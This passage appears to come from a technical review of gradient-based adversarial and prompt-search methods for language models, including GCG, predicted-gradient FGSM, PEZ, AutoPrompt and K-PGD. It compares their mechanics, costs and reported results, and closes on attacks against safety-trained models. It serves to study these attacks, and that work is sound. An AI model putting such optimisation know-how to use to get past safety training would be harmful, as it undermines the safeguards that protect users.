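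The gradient's first choice raises the loss by only 0.39 more than a random token does. Checking 50 tokens instead of one raises it by another 2.12, and the loss is still rising at 100 tokens. As with Wallace and colleagues' triggers, the extra checks would add little if the ranking were accurate. This is strong evidence against picking one token from one gradient, at least for this objective.

The attack with 50 checks also beat random tokens on the other five models Chan and colleagues tested, three larger versions of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. The difference in loss ranged from 1.19 to 2.33, compared with 2.51 on the smallest GPT-2. But the random control uses one token and no checks, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of the gradient's ranking from the effect of checking 50 candidates. The table doesn't include a control that picks the best of 50 random tokens. If that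 control also had a loss of about 11, the gradient's shortlist would have contributed almost nothing.

The comparison between the first choice and a random token isn't perfectly matched either. With a shortlist of one, the attack keeps the original token whenever the first choice would lower the loss. It may change fewer tokens than the random control, in which case each change does more damage than the averages suggest.

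By the published formula, the loss also depends on how well the model predicts every token of the altered text, including the substitutes. A new token can therefore raise the loss by making later tokens harder to predict, by being hard to predict itself, or both. The gradient at the token's embedding reflects only the first effect, because it treats the token as an input, not a prediction target. The forward check measures both effects. Some of the gain from checking more tokens may come from finding ones that are themselves improbable, which the estimate would miss even if the model were perfectly linear. This wouldn't arise with a classifier, whose correct label stays the same when a word changes.

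### Replacing the gradient with a prediction

If these attacks can tolerate a poor ranking, they may not need an exact gradient. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, replace it with a guess that needs no backward pass. They first collect real gradients for a set of prompts and fit a linear regression that predicts the gradient from one of the model's hidden states:

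predicted gradient = A × hidden state + b

The attack then runs the model only up to the layer with that hidden state and multiplies by A. The regression applies to one model, one objective and one kind of prompt, so changing any of these requires a new A and b.

They tested this with FGSM, the one-step attack from image research, on the input embeddings of Qwen3-4B. The attack didn't have to produce real tokens. With the exact gradient, it succeeded on 12.6% of the prompts and processed 5.1 prompts per second. With the predicted gradient, it succeeded on 6.8% but processed 60.5 per second. That makes about 4.1 successes per second instead of 0.65, not counting the time needed to fit the regression.

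Ciosek and colleagues also use predicted gradients in GCG. The possible saving depends on the number of forward checks. With 128 checks per round, the whole round takes about as much computation as 131 forward passes, and the backward pass accounts for two of these, so removing it would save only 1.5%. With eight checks, it would save 18%. If the prediction also misses good tokens, the extra rounds could easily require more computation than removing the backward pass saves.

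The same experiments include a comparison of one step with several. These are the success rates on Qwen3-4B.

| Gradient | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 12.6% | 16.5% | 32.4% | 35.6% |
| Predicted | 6.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 3.9% |

With exact gradients, ten-step attacks succeed almost three times as often as one-step attacks. The success rate also rises on two other models, from 24.5% to 72.1% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 18.6% to 49.3% on Llama-2-7B. If the one-step and ten-step attacks had the same limit on how far each coordinate could move, this is good evidence that the loss isn't linear within that limit, because extra steps wouldn't help if it were.

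Recomputing a predicted gradient brings no such benefit. The regression was trained on ordinary prompts, and after the first step the embeddings no longer match those of an ordinary prompt, so the gradients it predicts for later steps may be less accurate. Ten small steps help only if each new gradient is accurate enough to correct the path.

This is clearer evidence for small steps than the T-PGD experiments provide, because the same attack runs with different numbers of steps and no decoder. But the successful inputs are perturbed embeddings, which an attacker who can submit only text would still have to turn into tokens.

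## PEZ: keeping a continuous prompt between steps

Testing whether retained state helps requires two searches that compute their gradients at the same point and differ only in what they keep afterwards. Work on prompts comes close to this. A prompt is a short string of tokens that accompanies an input and helps a model with fixed weights do a task. The search for a prompt lowers the loss instead of raising it, but like an attack, it has to end on real tokens. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) proposed PEZ for this problem in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*.

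### Snapping a copy

PEZ starts from the embeddings of random tokens and repeats three steps:

1. Make a copy of the continuous prompt and snap each vector in the copy to the nearest token's embedding.
2. Run the model on the snapped copy and compute the gradient there.
3. Multiply the gradient by a learning rate and subtract the result from the continuous prompt.

At the end, it snaps the continuous prompt and returns the tokens.

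The simpler alternative rounds the prompt to the nearest tokens after every step, much as Behjati and colleagues do, but this loses any step too short to reach a new token. Wen and colleagues took their solution from research on neural networks with binary weights. Early methods for training these networks rounded the weights after each update, while later ones kept a continuous copy of the weights and consistently reached higher accuracy.

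The worked example shows the difference, but the sign of the update is reversed because the attacker wants to raise the loss. The updates start from a, and each one adds the learning rate times the gradient.

| Learning rate | Snapping the prompt itself | PEZ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | stays at a | c from step 4 |
| 0.5 | c from step 1 | c from step 1 |
| 3 | alternates between b and a | b, a, then c from step 3 |

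At a learning rate of 3, PEZ first moves to b, the same mistake that one-shot substitution makes. The gradients at a and b have opposite signs along the first coordinate and the same sign along the second. As the updates accumulate in the continuous prompt, they cancel along the first coordinate and build up along the second, which leads PEZ to c. Wen and colleagues likewise argue that accumulating gradients makes the search less sensitive to the learning rate and to noise in the data.

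At a rate of 0.1, PEZ computes four identical gradients before the word changes, because the snapped copy stays at a until then. Four steps of 0.1 therefore have the same effect as one step of 0.4. If the data stay the same, the gradients provide no new information about the loss until some token in the prompt changes, so PEZ's short steps don't reduce the linearisation error in moving from one token to the next.

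The nearest-token rule has a distance penalty, ‖d‖²/(2α), which shrinks as the step multiplier α grows. PEZ's short steps relax this penalty gradually, in effect trying α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on until another token beats the current one. PEZ therefore tends to reach a good nearby word before a distant one with an inflated estimate, and nobody has to guess α in advance. The steps are exactly equivalent to increasing α only until the first token change, because after that the continuous prompt also contains older gradients.

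### A gradient at a token or at the perturbed point

T-PGD also keeps its perturbed vector, but it computes each gradient at that vector. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) explains that PEZ instead computes gradients at real tokens, while its continuous prompt may move away from them. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) note that PEZ always converts its prompt to tokens before running the model, whereas GBDA and their own method run the model on mixtures of tokens.

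T-PGD measures the loss at points between words, so its path can follow the loss as it curves there, but those points don't correspond to any text. In PEZ, every forward pass gives the loss of a prompt that someone could type. Each pass therefore also serves as a forward check, and the search can save its best prompt so far without running extra passes. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* runs PEZ this way for 3,000 steps on each image and returns the prompt with the best score.

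The drawback is that PEZ measures the gradient at the snapped copy but applies it to the continuous prompt, and the two can drift far apart. In the worked example at a rate of 0.5, the snapped copy reaches c at once, where the gradient is (0, 1). The continuous prompt keeps climbing and is at (1, 5) after ten steps. If new data then reversed the gradient, the word would stay the same for another ten steps.

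Experiments with images give some evidence that optimizing a prompt away from real tokens can go wrong. Wen and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to find prompts from which the image generator Stable Diffusion would recreate a picture. On one dataset, a soft prompt, made of vectors that needn't match any token, scored 0.408 for similarity, while PEZ scored 0.697. The soft prompt's vectors suited CLIP's score but not the generator, even though they needed no decoding and Stable Diffusion shared its text encoder with the CLIP model that guided the search.

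### The baseline called AutoPrompt

The main baseline in the PEZ experiments is AutoPrompt-SGD. The original AutoPrompt (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) is a variant of the trigger search by Wallace and colleagues, and like that search, it runs the model on the k top-ranked tokens before choosing one. AutoPrompt-SGD omits this step. With k set to 10 or 100, the original method found a prompt that gave RoBERTa 91.4% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt.

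AutoPrompt-SGD takes a gradient step and projects the prompt itself onto the nearest tokens, without shortlisting or testing candidates. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the name, and it states that AutoPrompt substitutes tokens greedily while AutoPrompt-SGD uses projected gradient descent.

AutoPrompt-SGD and PEZ both compute gradients at real tokens and project to the nearest embedding. AutoPrompt-SGD then continues from the real tokens, while PEZ keeps a continuous prompt between steps. Comparing them therefore tests the effect of keeping the continuous prompt, but not whether the linear estimate produces a good shortlist of candidate tokens.

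The comparison is also an imperfect test of retained state, because the step sizes differed. In their language experiments, Wen and colleagues tuned PEZ over learning rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the baselines over 1, 3 and 10. That is reasonable, because a method that snaps its prompt to real tokens after each step needs longer steps to change them, and they show that such a method's results depend heavily on the learning rate. But any gain has to be credited to retained state together with the shorter steps it allows.

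"Hard Prompts Made Easy" left the full AutoPrompt out of its comparison because of the forward passes it requires. By the earlier rule of thumb, one AutoPrompt step with k = 100 takes about as much computation as 103 forward passes, while a PEZ step takes as much as three. The 5,000 steps that PEZ ran on SST-2 therefore took as much computation as about 146 AutoPrompt steps. Running AutoPrompt for that many steps would have shown whether PEZ beats checking a shortlist of candidates with forward passes.

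Wen and colleagues tried AutoPrompt on SST-2 with k = 1, which uses only the candidate ranked first by the linear estimate. AutoPrompt-SGD did better than this when it had an added fluency term. Wallace and colleagues had found the opposite, but their search normally checked several candidates. The distance penalty, which the linear ranking lacks, could explain the new result. But the result comes from a single dataset, and the two searches may differ in other ways.

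### How much the continuous prompt gained

In the main language experiment, each method placed ten tokens before the text and used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) as the classifier. The table gives average validation accuracy over five runs, with standard errors. FluentPrompt, from Shi and colleagues, is AutoPrompt-SGD with a fluency term and random noise in each step. All the methods in the table that produce real tokens use the fluency term, except where marked.

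| Method | SST-2 | AG News | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt-SGD | 87.56 ± 0.35 | 74.36 ± 0.47 | 87.75 ± 0.17 |
| FluentPrompt | 88.33 ± 0.35 | 74.62 ± 0.24 | 87.42 ± 0.18 |
| PEZ | 88.05 ± 0.55 | 76.94 ± 0.48 | 87.78 ± 0.19 |
| PEZ without the fluency term | 88.12 ± 0.15 | 77.06 ± 0.20 | 87.70 ± 0.21 |
| Soft prompt | 93.35 ± 0.01 | 92.76 ± 0.01 | 94.65 ± 0.01 |

PEZ and AutoPrompt-SGD score about the same on the two sentiment tasks. On AG News, PEZ leads by 2.58 points, nearly four standard errors. That lead is about a seventh of the 18.4-point gap between AutoPrompt-SGD and the soft prompt, so having to end on real tokens lowers the score far more than snapping to them at every step does.

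Even PEZ's lead on AG News may depend on tuning. Shi and colleagues report 76.43% for FluentPrompt with ten tokens on the same model and dataset, which is 1.8 points above Wen and colleagues' figure for FluentPrompt and half a point below PEZ. Shi and colleagues used a different batch size and optimiser, and also tried a learning rate of 0.3. FluentPrompt discards its continuous vector at every step, so if the higher figure is right, a well-tuned search does almost as well as PEZ without keeping that vector.

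PEZ also scored higher than AutoPrompt-SGD in the image experiments, but by smaller margins. On four datasets, with 100 images from each and five runs, PEZ scored 0.697, 0.674, 0.602 and 0.711 for similarity to the original image, and AutoPrompt-SGD scored 0.689, 0.669, 0.595 and 0.702. The largest difference was 0.009, and Wen and colleagues give no standard errors for these scores. Their PEZ runs used AdamW, an optimiser that keeps a running average of past gradients. If AutoPrompt-SGD used AdamW too, it also carried some information from one step to the next, which would shrink the difference.

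The gain was larger when Wen and colleagues tried the five best SST-2 prompts from each method on four larger language models without further tuning.

| Model | AutoPrompt-SGD | PEZ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 78.19 ± 2.68 | 79.72 ± 3.26 |
| T5-LM-XL | 56.01 ± 1.67 | 63.30 ± 2.30 |
| OPT-2.7B | 73.69 ± 1.63 | 77.18 ± 3.82 |
| OPT-6.7B | 65.28 ± 1.75 | 72.39 ± 1.82 |

The leads of about seven points on T5-LM-XL and OPT-6.7B are more than two and a half standard errors, although five prompts are too few to estimate those errors well. The two methods tie on the model used for the search but differ on other models, which the linearity argument does not predict.

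Keeping the prompt continuous didn't make it readable. One PEZ prompt for SST-2 begins "negative vibeThis immatureollywood", and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods in this experiment produced coherent English. Shi and colleagues got more readable prompts with FluentPrompt, which snaps at every step. Their five-token prompt "Kubrick, "The Shining" gave 87.5% accuracy on SST-2 with a perplexity of 13.1, while an AutoPrompt-SGD prompt gave 87.6% with a perplexity above a million. The lower perplexity comes from FluentPrompt's fluency term, since both methods move and snap in the same way. *BayesPrompt* (2026) claims that no earlier method combined fluency with high confidence in the task's answer. The Kubrick prompt seems to be an exception, if accuracy is a fair proxy for confidence.

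### K-PGD: making the snap cheaper

Every method in this family has to find the token embedding nearest to a given vector, which normally means comparing the vector with the whole vocabulary. *K-PGD*, an anonymous manuscript marked as under review for ICLR 2026, speeds up this search. It groups the token embeddings into clusters in advance, compares the vector with the centre of each cluster, and then searches only the few closest clusters. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens in 1,024 clusters of equal size, searching the closest four takes about 1,220 comparisons. Unlike PEZ, K-PGD replaces the prompt itself with the nearest token embeddings at every step, so it doesn't keep a continuous prompt between steps.

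A shortcut like this can miss the nearest token, so *K-PGD* bounds the error with a certificate. Each cluster has a radius R, the distance from its centre to its farthest member. If the centre's cosine similarity with the vector is s, every member scores between s − R and s + R. Suppose the best cluster in the search has s = 0.80 and R = 0.05, so all its tokens score at least 0.75. If no token outside the search can score above 0.70, the certificate is 0 and the result is exact. If one could score as high as 0.90, the certificate is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15.

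PEZ's convergence theorem covers the lookup but doesn't guarantee that the loss falls. For a discrete vocabulary, it assumes that the learning rate is at most 1 divided by the maximum curvature, and it guarantees only that the prompt eventually moves very little in some step. Even a search that never leaves its first token meets that guarantee. The experiments used step settings of 2, 5, 8 and 10 without measuring the curvature, so it's unclear whether the theorem applies to them.

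The study tested attacks on a GPT-2 classifier at 11 settings for the number of clusters, with ten trials at each. *K-PGD* had the higher success rate at all 11, with 85.5% against 61.5% at the lowest setting and 96.5% against 93.0% at the highest. It was faster at only seven, and the manuscript describes the time savings as uneven.

These results are hard to trust. Standard PGD uses no clusters, yet its success rate rises from 61.5% to 93.0% as the cluster setting increases, so something else must have changed between the rows. The manuscript also gives the third dataset as SNLI in one passage and AG News in another. An approximate lookup has no obvious reason to beat an exact one, though it may sometimes miss the current token and return a different one, where an exact lookup would have returned the current token and undone the step. That would fit the four settings in which *K-PGD* changed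 more tokens than standard PGD, but not the other seven.

The lookup also seems unlikely to be the bottleneck in a model like this. Shin and colleagues note that scoring the whole vocabulary takes as many multiplications as a language model's output layer, which is about 39 million per token in the smallest GPT-2. The rest of the network needs about 85 million for a forward pass, or roughly 255 million for a gradient by the usual rule of thumb. Removing the lookup would therefore save about 13% of the time, unless its code was slow. In the study, the time fell by 84% in one setting and more than quadrupled in another.

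### Continuous and discrete search since 2025

PEZ is still used as a baseline. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reimplements it for image classification, with the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate of 0.1, as in the original image experiments. The paper summarises PEZ as a method that projects the prompt onto the nearest tokens at each step. That description would fit AutoPrompt-SGD equally well, because it omits the continuous prompt that PEZ keeps between steps.

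*Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search* (2026) compares a continuous search with two discrete ones, BDPL and RLPrompt, on ordinary language tasks. The continuous search uses no gradients, so it can't test the linear estimate. The discrete scores in the main table come from an earlier paper, and according to the appendix, methods like BDPL are sensitive to the random seed when there are few training examples. A gap of a few points between the two kinds of search could therefore come from the experimental set-up.

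Computing budgets also differ greatly. To reconstruct the input that produced a given output, *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) ran GCG for 700 rounds with 700 candidates each, or roughly 490,700 forward passes. By the rule of thumb, the 3,000 PEZ steps for one image take as much computation as 9,000 forward passes of a much smaller model. Although the tasks differ, a ranking of methods would mean little if it ignored this gap.

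Geisler and colleagues report that earlier continuous methods had negligible success in attacks on safety-trained models, and that their own PGD matched discrete search while running up to ten times faster. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared attacks on such models under the same compute limit and found that PEZ and GBDA beat HotFlip but trailed most newer discrete searches.
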